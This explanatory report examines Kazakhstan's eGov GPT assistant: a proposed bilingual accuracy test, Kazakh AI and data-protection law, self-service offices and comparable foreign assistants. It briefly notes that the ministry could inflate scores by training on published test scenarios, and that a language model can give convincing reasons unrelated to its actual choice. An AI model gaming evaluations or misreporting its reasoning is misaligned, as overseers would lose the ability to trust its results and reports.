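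Requests that mix Kazakh and Russian are the hardest for some models but not others. *Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on the same 500 risky questions in Kazakh, Russian and mixed form. Llama 3.1 gave more unsafe answers to the mixed versions (86) than to the Kazakh (50) or Russian ones (34), while YandexGPT gave fewer to the mixed versions (36) than to the Kazakh (65) or Russian ones (42). *Stereotype Bias in a Bilingual Setting* (Laiyk, Orel and colleagues, 2026), which covers 5,634 statements, found the strongest bias in mixed text. Neither study measures whether a person would get the right service. But eGov GPT can use several models, and the results varied so much between models that good performance by one is weak evidence of good performance by another.

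The speech recogniser may fail on a sentence that the language model would have understood. *A Study of Multilingual End-to-End Speech Recognition for Kazakh, Russian, and English* (2021) describes an early recogniser that could handle a change of language between sentences but not within one, although changes within a sentence are common in Kazakhstan. Developers have since made handling mixed language an explicit aim. In GSMA's *Bridging the Language Gap*, a member of the KazLLM team says that people often switch languages mid-sentence and that the model needed to understand this. Konyashkin's remark about mixed phrasing suggests that eGov GPT has the same aim, but it does not show how accurately the assistant handles mixed speech.

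### Ahn's proposal for a public test

On 30 November 2026, Ahn proposed testing eGov GPT directly and publishing the results. For every service it handles, native speakers would write the same realistic scenarios in Kazakh and Russian. Several testers would put each scenario to the assistant in typed and spoken form. Requests that mix the two languages would form a separate group. The testers would use dedicated accounts on terminals in several offices and in the eGov Mobile app.

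For each request, the testers would use official procedures to judge whether the assistant found the right service and guided the person correctly. They would also record whether it called in a consultant when it should. Ahn wants the test to follow each request to its outcome because the earlier tests of eGov AI checked only answers. The sources cited here include no reply from the ministry, though the article is only a few days old.

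Using the same scenarios in both languages solves the main problem with the figures of 84% and 86%. If the assistant can replace a lost card in Russian but not in Kazakh, the difficulty of the service cannot explain the difference. Testing both typed and spoken requests helps locate the fault. If typed requests in Kazakh succeeded 90% of the time and spoken ones 75%, for example, the developers would know to work on speech recognition before retraining the language model.

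The mixed group needs a clear definition, because counting every message with a Russian loanword would fill it with ordinary Kazakh, as Savelyev's first rule did. There is no single correct way to mix two languages, so testers could get more natural requests by reading a short list of facts, such as "you lost your card yesterday and still have your phone", and describing the situation in their own words.

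### How many requests the test would need

Suppose that eGov GPT really succeeds with 90% of requests in Russian and 85% in Kazakh. A small test could easily miss this difference. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of requests needed in each language is then about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

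In this formula, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 from the 80% power. The size of the difference has the largest effect, because the formula squares it. To distinguish eGov AI's two scores, 84% and 86%, a test would need about 5,000 requests in each language.

The 680 requests have to be independent. If five testers type the same scenario in similar words, the assistant will often succeed or fail with all five, so they provide much less information than five different scenarios. With a correlation of 0.5 between testers, each group of five would be worth

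5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent requests

The test would then need about 2,040 requests per language, based on 408 scenarios. Writing more scenarios and using fewer testers for each would be more efficient.

Matching can reduce the number again, because many scenarios will succeed or fail in both languages. If only 10% of scenarios had different results in Kazakh and Russian, and Russian was ahead by five points overall, about 310 matched pairs would be enough. Nobody knows before the test how many results will differ, so planning for 680 is safer.

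A full test would have six groups of requests, covering Kazakh, Russian and mixed speech in both typed and spoken form. At 680 requests per group, that makes 4,080. At ten minutes each, including recording the result, they would take 680 hours, or about three weeks for six people. Writing and checking the scenarios could easily take as long again. That is a modest amount of work for a national service, and staff have already marked 2,475 Kazakh answers by hand for eGov AI.

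If the 680 requests in each group are spread over 50 services, each service gets only about 14 requests per group. If 12 of those 14 succeeded, the margin of error would be roughly 18 percentage points either way. The test could reveal a general problem with Kazakh, but it would probably miss a moderate problem with Kazakh requests for school enrolment. The ministry could run larger tests for the few services where mistakes do the most harm.

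Following requests to their outcome is harder than counting them, because a dedicated test account can't change its owner's address or enrol a child in school without creating a false official record. The ministry could supply fictional people in a copy of the state's databases, but that copy might not behave like the real system. It would be simpler to take every test request as far as the confirmation screen and follow a smaller number to the end with volunteers who actually need the service. Most differences between languages should appear before that screen, because the form that reaches the agency is much the same whichever language the person used in the chat.

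The ministry could also improve its score without improving the service, for example by training the assistant on the published scenarios. To prevent this, a university or another outside body could keep most of the scenarios secret and replace them for each round.

Success rates alone would not show some kinds of unequal service. A Kazakh speaker might have to answer six clarifying questions to get the right certificate when a Russian speaker needed to answer only one. The assistant might also reply to a Kazakh message in Russian, as Goloburda and colleagues saw some models do even when instructed to use Kazakh. Testers could record the time taken, the number of questions and the language of each reply with almost no extra work.

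## Citizens' rights and official responsibility under Kazakh law

If a public test showed that eGov GPT serves Kazakh speakers worse than Russian speakers, the Kazakh speakers could rely on Article 6 of Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which requires those who create and operate AI systems to exclude any discrimination, including by language or place of residence. The text doesn't mention intent, so a gap might breach it even if it arose only because developers had too little Kazakh text. But it sets no threshold, so a judge would have to decide how large a gap is unlawful. A person whose request failed in Kazakh would also find it hard to show that it would have succeeded in Russian.

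President Tokayev signed the law on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026, about three months before the assistant opened. Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), lawyers at the Kazakh firm AEQUITAS, describe it in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* as the first law devoted to AI in the Eurasian Economic Union, a bloc of five former Soviet states.

Kazakhstan's Digital Code (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2026), adopted on 9 January 2026, covers digital data, signatures and automated decisions, and overrides other laws that conflict with it. It took effect on 12 July, according to Moore Kazakhstan's *Digital Code of the Republic of Kazakhstan*, so it did not yet apply when eGov GPT launched.

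Parliament has recently added rules on automated processing to the personal data law, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Personal Data and their Protection* (2013). Most of the latest changes took effect on 25 August 2026, the day before Konyashkin's announcement, according to Baker McKenzie's *Kazakhstan New Amendments to Personal Data Legislation* (2026). Usmanova reported in *Kazakhstan plans to strengthen protection of citizens' personal data* (2026) that Madiyev has also said the new Constitution protects people against unlawful use of their data, including through digital technologies.

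### What users can ask for

The AI law defines a user as a person who uses an AI system for a specific function or task. Someone typing a request to eGov GPT fits that definition and has several rights.

| Right | Article | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Complete information about the system's characteristics and limitations | 7 | The law sets no format |
| Information about automated processing, its consequences and how to object | 7 | Applies when someone uses AI to make decisions about the user |
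| An explanation of results that affect the user's rights | 16 | The user agreement and other legislation set the procedure |
| Information about the data behind a decision | 16 | The user agreement sets the extent |
| Refusal to deal with an AI system | 16 | Does not apply where a law makes it compulsory |

A system's owner normally writes the user agreement, and so largely decides how much it has to explain. A very brief explanation might satisfy Article 16 if the agreement required nothing more. The owner must at least let people read the agreement before they start using the system.

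The best explanation of a mistake by eGov GPT would come from its records of what the user wrote, which services the assistant considered and which state data it fetched. Asking the language model for its reasons would be less reliable, because it can produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

Only a law can remove the right to refuse, so the ministry could not make eGov GPT compulsory by its own order. Someone who dislikes the assistant can keep using the ordinary form or, where the service allows it, go to an office. However, the AI law does not expressly oblige the state to keep an equally convenient alternative. Under the Digital Code, people who cannot identify themselves digitally can still receive public services if they prove their identity in another way the law recognises.

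The right also covers only interaction with an AI system. A person can decline to chat with eGov GPT, but an official might still assess their application using an algorithm that the applicant never interacts with.

The personal data law gives users some control over what happens to their conversations. It lets operators process data only for purposes set in advance, and only as much as those purposes require. If a parent mentions a divorce while asking about school enrolment, the operator would need a reason to keep that detail. The January 2026 text of the law also requires operators to store personal data in Kazakhstan. Before the National AI Platform uses personal data, its operator or the data's owner must remove details that identify people. These rules restrict training on conversations but do not ban it.

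Under the Digital Code, users can ask for their data to be deleted. The state can refuse if it needs the data to perform its functions or provide public services, which could cover much of what people tell eGov GPT. A refusal would be harder to justify for a question that never led to an application.

### Who answers for the system

Article 8 of the AI law makes everyone involved in creating and operating an AI system responsible for its results according to their role. The owner, user and holder (roughly, the body that runs the system but may not own it) must also keep the system under control as far as their roles require.

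The ministry is probably the owner of eGov GPT, and NITEC its holder. The agency that receives an application is responsible for its own decision. A citizen's share of control is probably limited to reading the application before approving it. Khamidullina and Greshnikov expect courts to hold users liable mainly for deliberate wrongdoing, so someone who overlooks the assistant's mistake is unlikely to be held liable.

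The legal responsibility of the companies that made the models is much less clear. Khamidullina and Greshnikov point out that the law does not define a developer, distributor or integrator (a company that builds a model into a larger system). If a fault in AlemLLM causes a mistake, the claimant might have to work out whether it came from the model, from software that NITEC added or from the instructions the ministry approved. A citizen has no access to any of these, so a sensible rule would hold one public body liable first and let it recover the compensation from whoever was at fault.

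### Guiding, drafting and deciding

An AI system guides when it tells someone what to do, such as which service to request. It drafts when it prepares a document that a person adopts, such as an application that a citizen signs or a refusal that an official signs. It decides when its output changes someone's rights without a person's approval.

eGov GPT guides people and drafts their applications. No official account describes it as granting or refusing anything. An agency's own software may still decide afterwards, especially when the answer needs only a database lookup. The Digital Code even lets a digital system sign similar documents automatically with its owner's signature, provided that they do not express an intention to create, change or end civil rights and obligations.

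Citizens have the most specific protection against automated decisions. The main provision, Article 43 of the Digital Code, covers "fully automated" decisions, defined as those made "without human involvement in assessing the circumstances or approving the result". A person affected by one can ask whether an algorithm was involved and which factors mattered most. If the decision has legal consequences or can affect the person's rights, they can also request a review involving an authorised specialist.

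Article 43 leaves the details, including the deadline for the review, to other legislation. It also protects trade secrets, so an applicant might learn that income was the decisive factor but not see the algorithm.

Article 19-1 of the personal data law bans automated processing that would create, change or end a person's rights, unless the person consents or the law provides a basis for it. The operator must explain the process, allow an objection and answer it within three working days. According to Morgan Lewis' *Republic of Kazakhstan Data Protection Law* (2026), the rules prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing, and a new definition of such processing was due in August.

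| Law | Who has the right | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| AI law, Article 7 | The user of the system | A decision made using AI |
| Digital Code, Article 43 | The person whose data the system processed | A fully automated decision |
| Personal data law, Article 19-1 | The person whose data the system processed | Processing without the operator's participation that changes rights |

Decisions with some human involvement must still meet broader principles. Article 5(3) of the Digital Code requires transparency, non-discrimination and some user control whenever algorithmic or automated decisions affect people's rights. Article 9(4) requires state bodies to give reasons for decisions they make with digital technologies. This duty also covers a decision that an algorithm drafted and an official signed. Neither article sets a procedure or a deadline.

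### Which risk and autonomy class fits eGov GPT

The AI law classifies systems by risk and by autonomy. The owner or holder assigns the risk class. The law does not specify who assigns the autonomy class, so the owner or holder presumably does that too.

The law as originally adopted defined three risk classes by what would happen if a system malfunctioned or stopped. In the minimal class, users would hardly notice. In the medium class, they could suffer material damage or moral harm (roughly, distress). In the high class, the failure could cause an emergency or serious harm to users, the economy or national security. Parliament amended this part of the law in June 2026, so the current wording may differ.

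Medium risk seems the best fit for eGov GPT because a malfunction could send people to the wrong service, and someone who misses a benefit as a result loses money. A shutdown alone would suggest minimal risk, since people could return to the ordinary forms. The case for high risk will become stronger if the assistant becomes the main way to reach most public services, as the government intends.

The autonomy classes depend on how much people can control. A low-autonomy system only offers options or recommendations, and a person always makes the final choice. A medium-autonomy system makes decisions itself, but a person can correct or cancel them. A high-autonomy system makes decisions that nobody can correct or cancel.

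eGov GPT clearly does not belong in the high class, since users can reject its suggestions and agencies can refuse the applications. The ministry could argue for low autonomy because the user always has the last word before an application goes out. GRATA International's *Digital Compliance 2026*, an analysis by a law firm, rejects a similar argument for online shops. In its view, the person who makes the final choice must work on the owner's side, and a customer's click does not count. No employee checks each product that a shop's algorithm recommends, so the firm treats the algorithm as acting autonomously.

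On that reading, eGov GPT's choice of service would have medium autonomy, because no official approves each suggestion. One could object that the law refers only to "a person", and that an official often decides on the application later. The classification has little effect for now, because the AI law provides for special rules only for high autonomy. Its bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people apply to every class.

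The risk class matters more. According to Khamidullina and Greshnikov, high-risk systems that count as critical infrastructure need an audit and extensive documentation. An owner can therefore save work by choosing a lower class. For eGov GPT, the ministry probably has that incentive, and it also writes the documentation rules.

It is unclear whether the ministry has published eGov GPT's class, user agreement or risk assessment. Under the AI law, users must be able to read the agreement before they start using the system. The owner must also assess the risks and update the assessment at least once a year, but the law does not expressly require the owner to publish it.

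### The wrong service and a missed deadline

Suppose a father writes that his son is starting school, and the assistant prepares an application to transfer between schools instead of one for first-grade enrolment. He submits it, waits for an answer and learns of the mistake after enrolment has closed. The assistant guided him badly, but there was no automated decision about his son, so Article 43 gives him no right to a specialist's review.

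He has a better argument under the AI law. Its definition of a system's "result" includes information as well as decisions, and Article 21 makes the owner responsible for ensuring that results comply with legislation. He could argue that the assistant named a service whose rules did not fit his son. The ministry could reply that a poor suggestion is not unlawful in itself and that he approved the application. Khamidullina and Greshnikov note that user agreements usually limit the owner's liability, which might also help the ministry.

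He most needs a school place, but the AI law has no rule that reopens a missed deadline. His best chance is to apply for the correct service at once, attach the conversation and ask the school or local authority to accept a late application. The enrolment rules determine whether it may do so.

If the father wants money instead, Article 24 of the AI law refers him to the Civil Code. Khamidullina and Greshnikov report that the code has no special provisions on damage caused by autonomous AI, so courts would probably apply the general rules. He would then have to prove an unlawful act, fault and a direct causal link to his loss. They consider it virtually impossible to prove that a particular programmer or owner was at fault when the harm comes from complex machine learning.

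That is too pessimistic for some mistakes by a public assistant. The father would not need to explain how the model works internally if he could show that staff had received many reports of this confusion and done nothing. The lack of a warning about the assistant's limitations would also help him, because Article 7 requires that information. He would still have to persuade a court that, without the bad advice, he would have applied correctly and on time.

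### A wrong detail that the user confirms

In another case, a woman moves to flat 21, but the assistant enters flat 12 and she confirms the application without noticing. Although the assistant drafted the application, it becomes hers when she approves it. Under Article 46 of the Digital Code, proper digital authentication counts as expressing a person's will to receive a public service.

How she confirmed the application affects what she can prove. If she used a digital signature, the software had to let her read the document first, ask for explicit confirmation and notify her afterwards. It also generally had to let her save a signed copy. That copy shows what she approved, which may weaken a compensation claim but help find the mistake.

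A one-time code or biometric confirmation gives her weaker evidence. The Digital Code states that such confirmation is not a digital signature and does not guarantee that the content stays unchanged. If she remembers seeing "21" on the screen, she may need the operator's logs to prove it. The ministry could remove much of this uncertainty by sending every user a copy of the completed application, whichever confirmation method they used.

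She can get the record corrected without proving anyone was at fault. Under Article 25 of the personal data law, the operator must correct personal data within one working day if documents confirm the right information. A tenancy agreement or proof of ownership might be enough, though the address register may have its own requirements. She should also check services that have already copied the wrong address.

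Her confirmation would probably weaken a claim for compensation, but it should not rule one out. If the screen showed only "residence registration" and hid the flat number, the state would be holding her responsible for something she could not see. Article 38 of the Digital Code makes owners and holders liable for harm from their unlawful actions or failures to act, in the cases that other laws specify. An unreadable confirmation screen would be easier to prove in court than a fault inside a language model.

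### A refusal that an algorithm drafts

The government planned to introduce a separate system for social assistance from October 2026. Its algorithm would search state databases for people who may qualify, according to The Times of Central Asia. An applicant would submit one application, and the system would collect the information and draft the decision. A local government body would make the final decision.

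There is no confirmation that the system has started operating. In October, Ак Жайык reported that Prime Minister Bektenov had discussed digital social protection, including the digital family card, benefit reform and the use of AI to analyse labour risks. That month the government approved new rules for targeted social assistance, which take account of ability to work and family composition, according to Forbes.kz's *Правительство Казахстана утвердило правила предоставления адресной соцпомощи* (2026). Neither the discussion nor the new rules show that an algorithm is drafting decisions.

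Suppose the system, once running, drafts a refusal because a database wrongly lists a car that the family sold last year. An official reads the draft for a minute and signs it. Under the normal reading of Article 43, a decision is fully automated only if no one assessed the facts or approved the result. The signature alone would therefore take away the family's right to a specialist's review under that article.

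A court could read the article more strictly and also count a decision as fully automated if a person approved it without assessing the circumstances. That reading would fit the article's purpose better, because a hurried signature does little to protect the applicant. An official who handles 80 drafts in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, including time to check several databases.

Article 7 of the AI law covers decisions that someone makes "using" AI, but the right belongs to the user of the system, who here may be the official. The January text of the personal data law protects the applicant, but it defines automated processing as processing without the operator's participation. A family could therefore not be covered by any of the three laws, even though an algorithm had written its refusal.

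The family can still demand reasons from the local body and challenge the refusal. They should ask which facts led to it and show that the car is no longer theirs. The official cannot reasonably answer that the computer recommended a refusal, because the local body is responsible for the decision.

Appeals would catch only some of the mistakes. Suppose the algorithm drafts 300 wrong refusals and officials correct a third of them, leaving 200 families wrongly refused. If one in ten of these families appeals and every appeal succeeds, 180 still go without money they should have received. People who need assistance may have little time to appeal, so showing every applicant the data before the official decides would be more effective.

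Errors in these databases will soon affect more people. From 1 January 2027, several benefits will depend on how the digital family card assesses a family's welfare, according to Radio Azattyq's *Некоторые пособия станут недоступными для обеспеченных казахстанцев* (2026). If the card places a poor family in too high a group, even a careful official may refuse a benefit by relying on that assessment. The family would need a way to challenge the assessment as well as the refusal.

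The card might also fall under Article 17 of the AI law, which bans AI systems that classify people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics unless a law provides for it. If the card is such a system, a government resolution alone would not be enough to authorise the grading.

### Conflicts among the three laws

GRATA International finds systemic inconsistencies in the new legislation and warns that they create "grey areas". The social-assistance case shows one of them. The AI law gives rights to users when AI contributes to a decision, while the Digital Code gives rights to the person affected when no human takes part.

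Even with the Digital Code's priority over other laws, the more natural reading is that the two laws add to each other, because a system can comply with both. They conflict only if following one would break the other. A state body might still argue that Article 43 is now the complete rule and that people can demand explanations only of fully automated decisions.

The laws also rely on one another for important details. Article 21 of the AI law refers to the personal data law for decisions based only on automated processing. Article 43 of the Digital Code refers to other legislation for the procedure and deadlines, and Article 16 of the AI law partly leaves explanations to the user agreement. As a result, a citizen may have to read four documents to find out how to ask a question.

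None of the sources cited here contains an official answer to these criticisms. The June amendments introduced a new definition of automated processing, which may have narrowed some of the gaps. Astana Hub's review of the main changes does not list Article 19-1 among the amended articles, so the ban may be unchanged.

### Remedies in practice

Once a user has confirmed an application, the most promising step depends on what went wrong.

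| Problem | First step | Deadline for the response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong service | Apply for the right one and ask for late acceptance if necessary | Depends on the service |
| Wrong personal detail | Send documents that prove the right one | One working day |
| Automated processing that changes rights | Object to the operator | Three working days |
| Refusal signed by an official | Ask for reasons and challenge the decision | Not set by Article 9(4) or 43 |

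Users should save the conversation and a copy of the application while they still can. Under new rules described by Baker McKenzie, operators must log database operations that involve personal data with restricted access. Those logs could show whether a wrong value came from a state record or from the assistant, although a citizen might need a court's help to see them.

If the operator does not respond, the person can complain to the personal data authority. According to Morgan Lewis, that authority is currently the ministry. The ministry is also responsible for eGov GPT, so anyone complaining about how the assistant used their data would have to ask the ministry to investigate its own service.

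The personal data law provides for inspections of state bodies, but the ministry carries them out. A prosecutor, or a citizen whose rights have been violated, can trigger an unscheduled inspection. The head of the ministry approves the annual plan of scheduled inspections by 1 December, and the ministry must publish it by 20 December, so the 2027 plan should appear within weeks. State companies such as NITEC appear to face only unscheduled inspections, because scheduled ones are for state bodies.

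An independent data protection authority would remove this conflict of interest. A smaller reform would let an outside body handle complaints about systems the ministry owns or operates.

The remaining option is to go to court, where the type of claim may matter as much as the size of the loss. Khamidullina and Greshnikov report that Kazakh courts have a well-developed practice on personal data breaches and often hold companies liable, but have no comparable practice on AI. The personal data law also lets people claim compensation for material and moral harm if the operator mishandled their records. The woman with the wrong flat number might be able to claim under that law. The father who missed the enrolment deadline probably could not, because the assistant may have handled his data correctly while sending him to the wrong service.

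## Self-service offices and the role of staff

The state is now turning Public Service Centers, where people can get help with applications, into digital offices where visitors do most of the work themselves. According to the ministry's account in *В Казахстане открываются AI ЦОНы* (Брынюк, 2026), self-service terminals with eGov GPT take up 70% of the floor. Another 20% is an "expert zone" staffed by consultants, and the last 10% is a classroom where people learn to use digital services. There is no general queue, because visitors go to a terminal or computer instead of waiting for a clerk.

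The Astana office, Smart Point, is modelled on an Apple Store, according to Казахстанская правда's *В столице открылся ЦОН по принципу Apple Store* (2026). Масалёва (2026) describes an office in Shymkent where visitors sit in front of large screens with fast scanners within reach, and there are no service managers at desks.

Self-service in Kostanay is older than the assistant, as the city has had a digital center for several years. Тимофеев reports that in the first half of 2026 people in the region obtained more than 441,000 services by themselves, 259,000 more than a year earlier, while counter staff accepted about 176,000 applications. The city's office with eGov GPT opened months later, so the assistant's terminals there cannot have caused the growth.

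### From one office to 12 regions

The first digital office opened on 4 June 2026 in Zhezkazgan, in central Kazakhstan.

| Date in 2026 | Offices | Regions with an office |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | 1 | 1 |
| 11 August | 4 | 3 |
| 23 September | 5 | 4 |
| 18 November | 9 | 8 |
| 7 December | At least 12 | 12 |

By the August session, the first four offices had served more than 4,000 people, according to the Government of Kazakhstan. That is roughly 20 to 40 people per office per working day, depending on when each office opened. With 40 visitors a day, a single consultant working eight hours could spend 12 minutes with each. So even if these offices ran smoothly, that would be weak evidence of how well the model would work in a busy center.

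At that session, Bektenov ordered local administrations, the ministry and Government for Citizens to finish converting centers "in all regions" by the end of the year. The order could mean every center or at least one per region. Arman Kenzhegaliyev, who heads Government for Citizens, seems to intend the narrower goal. He told Тимофеев that the plan was to reach all regional capitals and large cities by the end of the year and then consider district centers.

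Even the narrower goal looks difficult. According to the newspaper Время, Madiyev said in October that four regions had offices, ten would finish preparing premises by the end of the year, and six still had to secure funding and set opening dates. These 20 regions include the three largest cities. If the 12 regions in the December count include Kostanay, eight still had no office, including at least four of the six that lacked secured funding in October.

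Money may explain some of the difference. Almaty's office opened with support from Halyk Bank and the Halyk charitable foundation, according to Forbes.kz's *Государственные услуги по-новому* (2026). The Kostanay region spent 260 million tenge (about $590,000) restoring the empty building that now houses its whole center, including the digital office. Regions without a donor or a suitable building may need longer.

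### One visit, from the terminal to the locker

Someone in Astana who needs a new identity card can type or speak the request at a terminal, and eGov GPT identifies the service. They then probably have to move to a separate document terminal, which accepts applications for identity cards and passports. The Times of Central Asia reports that people will also be able to request driving licences this way.

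Applying takes a few minutes, according to Forbes.kz. Producing the card takes longer, so the woman has to come back for it or have it delivered. To use a parcel locker, she must choose it when she applies, according to Government for Citizens' website, gov4c.kz. The organization advises people to ask an operator about the terms and cost, so the locker may not be free. Once the card is ready, she can collect it from her own compartment at any hour. Officials have not described how she unlocks it, though a code sent to her phone seems likely.

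Astana's office had such an area when the minister visited in July. In November the ministry still described round-the-clock collection as planned, presumably for the other offices. So weekend collection is available in at least one city but may not be standard elsewhere.

Lockers could spare counter staff a lot of work. In the first half of 2026, staff at the Kostanay region's centers handed out 222,000 results but accepted only 176,000 applications. Many visitors had probably applied elsewhere, or before January, and came only to collect a document.

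### How much a consultant does

The ministry stresses that consultants work in every digital office. They help visitors understand the services and complete the steps, though the amount of help varies.

| Type of service | Who prepares the application | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-service | The visitor, with eGov GPT | The visitor |
| Assisted service | The visitor, with a consultant's guidance | The visitor |
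| Full service | An employee | The visitor, or the employee with written consent where the law allows it |

The published description of the consultants' role is consistent with assisted service, but officials have not said whether a visitor can ask a consultant to take over the whole application. In Kostanay, the digital office is on the second floor of a larger center, so visitors can probably still find a clerk in the building. It is less clear where someone who used their legal right to refuse the assistant would go in an office like Shymkent's, which has no staffed desks.

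The 30% fall in applications to operators could overstate how much staff workload has fallen. If a consultant spends 20 minutes guiding someone through a form, the center may record the application as self-service, not as one made to an operator.

### People who may struggle with self-service

A person without a smartphone can use a terminal, since the office provides the screen and the internet connection. The Kostanay office also issues digital signatures. According to gov4c.kz, a signature stored on an identity card's chip lasts three years, while one kept on a computer or in a mobile app normally lasts one. The chip is therefore better for someone who applies only occasionally, if the terminal can read it. A basic mobile phone can receive one-time codes, but someone without a phone would need another way to confirm the application, or an employee to file it.

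The telephone is a limited substitute for a visit. The website lists only six tasks that callers can complete through the voice robot on the 1414 line, including booking a place in a center's queue, checking the status of documents and receiving a list of required papers by SMS.

A blind visitor can speak to eGov GPT, but the assistant also has to read its questions and the completed application aloud so that the visitor knows what they are approving. Officials have not mentioned headphones, screen-reading software or tactile keys at the terminals. A consultant could read out the screen, but other visitors might then overhear the person's address or diagnosis.

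The ordinary centers provide more specifically for people with disabilities. Each has at least one workplace where they can receive priority service. People in disability groups 1 and 2, the two most severe categories, can call 1414 to request a home visit from a specialist. Many blind people probably qualify, and a visit from a trained employee would help them more than a terminal they cannot read.

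Older people in villages may never reach a digital office, because the rollout starts in the cities. A classroom 100 kilometres away is little use to someone who needs one certificate. Veterans of the Second World War can also request home visits under the preferential scheme, but few are still alive, and old age alone does not qualify a person. Other people can order a visit from a "personal manager" through the website or by calling 1414, although gov4c.kz does not list the price or the areas covered. Video calls to an operator require a smartphone app. A relative can apply on the villager's behalf but needs a notarised power of attorney.

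Many villagers will therefore depend on ordinary district centers for some time. The authorities renovated one in the town of Tobyl this year and plan repairs in other towns and districts of the Kostanay region from 2027, which suggests that they do not expect to close these centers soon.

Being good with computers does not help when the state's records are wrong. Suppose a father wants to enrol his son in school, but the records do not link the boy to him. eGov GPT may find no child to enrol, and rephrasing the request will not help. A consultant can recognise the problem, but the body that keeps the record has to correct it. The voice robot can tell the father which documents he needs in order to correct a civil status record. Ideally, the consultant would send the correction request, keep the school application open and give the father the name of someone to contact. The official descriptions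 of the expert zone do not describe this level of service.

Visitors can report problems by scanning a QR code in any front office and attaching photos or video. Employees are then supposed to contact them and help. This should work well for the father, but not for someone without a smartphone, who may have more problems to report.

### Queues, staffing and handing people over

The government's case is strongest for simple requests. Тимофеев reports that getting a certificate takes about five minutes at a terminal in Kostanay. When visitors use the terminals on their own, staff have more time for people who need help, which Тимофеев presents as a more rational distribution of the staff's workload.

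The possible saving is large. Suppose that a busy center has 300 visitors a day. If clerks served everyone for 15 minutes, they would need 75 working hours, or more than nine full-time clerks. If only a third of the visitors needed 15 minutes with a consultant, the work would fall to

300 × 1/3 × 15 minutes = 1,500 minutes = 25 hours

Three consultants working eight-hour shifts could nearly cover that if they took no breaks and visitors arrived at a perfectly even rate. If half the visitors needed help, the center would need about five consultants. If it had only three, visitors would still queue, but for consultants instead of clerks. These figures are illustrative, because officials have not published waiting times, the number of consultants or the share of visitors who ask for help.

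The government has not said how the change will affect staffing levels, as The Times of Central Asia noted in August. If it cuts jobs as soon as visitors start using terminals, there may be nobody free to handle difficult cases. Consultants need different skills from clerks. They have to understand many services and notice when someone is confused, and some will have to teach. The published plans describe training for visitors but not for staff.

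No survey of visitors or employees appears to have been published, so officials are the main source on how well the offices work. Ahn's concern about whether the assistant will detect when a consultant is needed matters in practice here, because a confused visitor may keep answering its questions without realising that it cannot solve the problem. The terminal could show a button for calling a consultant on every screen and alert staff automatically after two failed attempts. If the ministry published how often visitors used the button and how often staff were alerted automatically, by service and language, it could see where the assistant fails and how many consultants an office needs.

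## Chat assistants in other governments

Kazakhstan is one of several countries with a chat assistant for public services, and some of the others have published figures that are missing for eGov GPT. The most similar assistant is Diia.AI, which is part of Diia, Ukraine's state portal and app. Russia's services portal, Gosuslugi, has an assistant called Robot Max, and Britain has GOV.UK Chat. New York City had the MyCity chatbot, which its new mayor decided to close in January 2026.

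| System | Does the chat complete services? | Model | Where it processes data | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eGov GPT | Prepares applications for about 50 | AlemLLM and others | Probably Kazakhstan, at least for terminals | None |
| Diia.AI | Yes, a few | Google's Gemini | Partly Diia's own systems, partly a cloud in an unstated location | Usage counts only |
| Gosuslugi | Planned for 50 | Not stated | Not stated | None |
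| GOV.UK Chat | No | Anthropic's Claude | European Union | Two pilots with accuracy scores |
| MyCity | No, it gave information | Not named, on Microsoft's cloud | Not stated | Journalists' tests |

"Not stated" and "none" refer to the sources cited here.

### Which assistants complete a service

When Ukraine's Diia.AI opened on the Diia portal in September 2025, it could explain many services but issue only one document, an income certificate. In May 2026 it reached the phone app, where it can also issue residence certificates for adults and children, according to *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) by the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation. It also notifies people of traffic fines and gives them a payment link, so payment may happen outside the chat. The ministry described the app version as an open beta test.

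The best-documented example is a request for a credit report, described in *Від цифрової до агентивної держави* (2026), a column on the "agentic state" by Ukraine's chief AI officer, Roman Kyslyi. When someone types "Get my credit history", the assistant checks whether they can still get a free report this year. If so, it takes their tax number from verified records, sends the request to the credit bureau and returns a PDF in the chat. If not, it gives the date when the next free report will be available.

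That meets the strict definition of obtaining a service by chat, with the user's explicit request apparently serving as confirmation. It is also an easy case, because a credit report or a residence certificate already exists as data, and the user doesn't have to make a decision, such as picking a school, or wait for someone else's consent, such as a landlord's. Diia.AI is therefore good evidence that eGov GPT could deliver certificates, but only weak evidence about the harder services on its list.

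By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used Diia.AI and received just over 6,000 certificates through it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. Digital State UA's *World's first national AI assistant?* gave an earlier count of 35,000 users and 1,000 documents. Both come to about three documents per 100 users. Many people may only have had questions, so this ratio, like eGov GPT's figures, is not a success rate.

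The income certificate was the only document Ukraine's assistant could issue. *A global case study from Google* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, reports that a quarter of all requests for the certificate came through the chat on the day it opened. The assistant issued 6,000 certificates in about six months. eGov GPT's 20,000 deliveries over four months average roughly 400 for each of its 50 services. The income certificate may be unusually popular, and Ukraine has more people, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that adding services matters more than making a few of them well known.

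In Ukraine, the number of messages was several times the number of users. In the first two weeks, 20,000 users sent 64,000 messages, or 3.2 each. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the portal assistant had received 2 million messages from 350,000 people, or 5.7 each. If eGov GPT's 150,000 "uses" were messages and its users sent them at similar rates, they came from about 26,000 to 47,000 people.

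EconoTimes also reported that 3 million people used the assistant in the phone app in its first month, far more than the portal ever reached. That figure depends on how the Ukrainian ministry defines a user. The app sends notices of fines automatically, and someone who only opened one might count.

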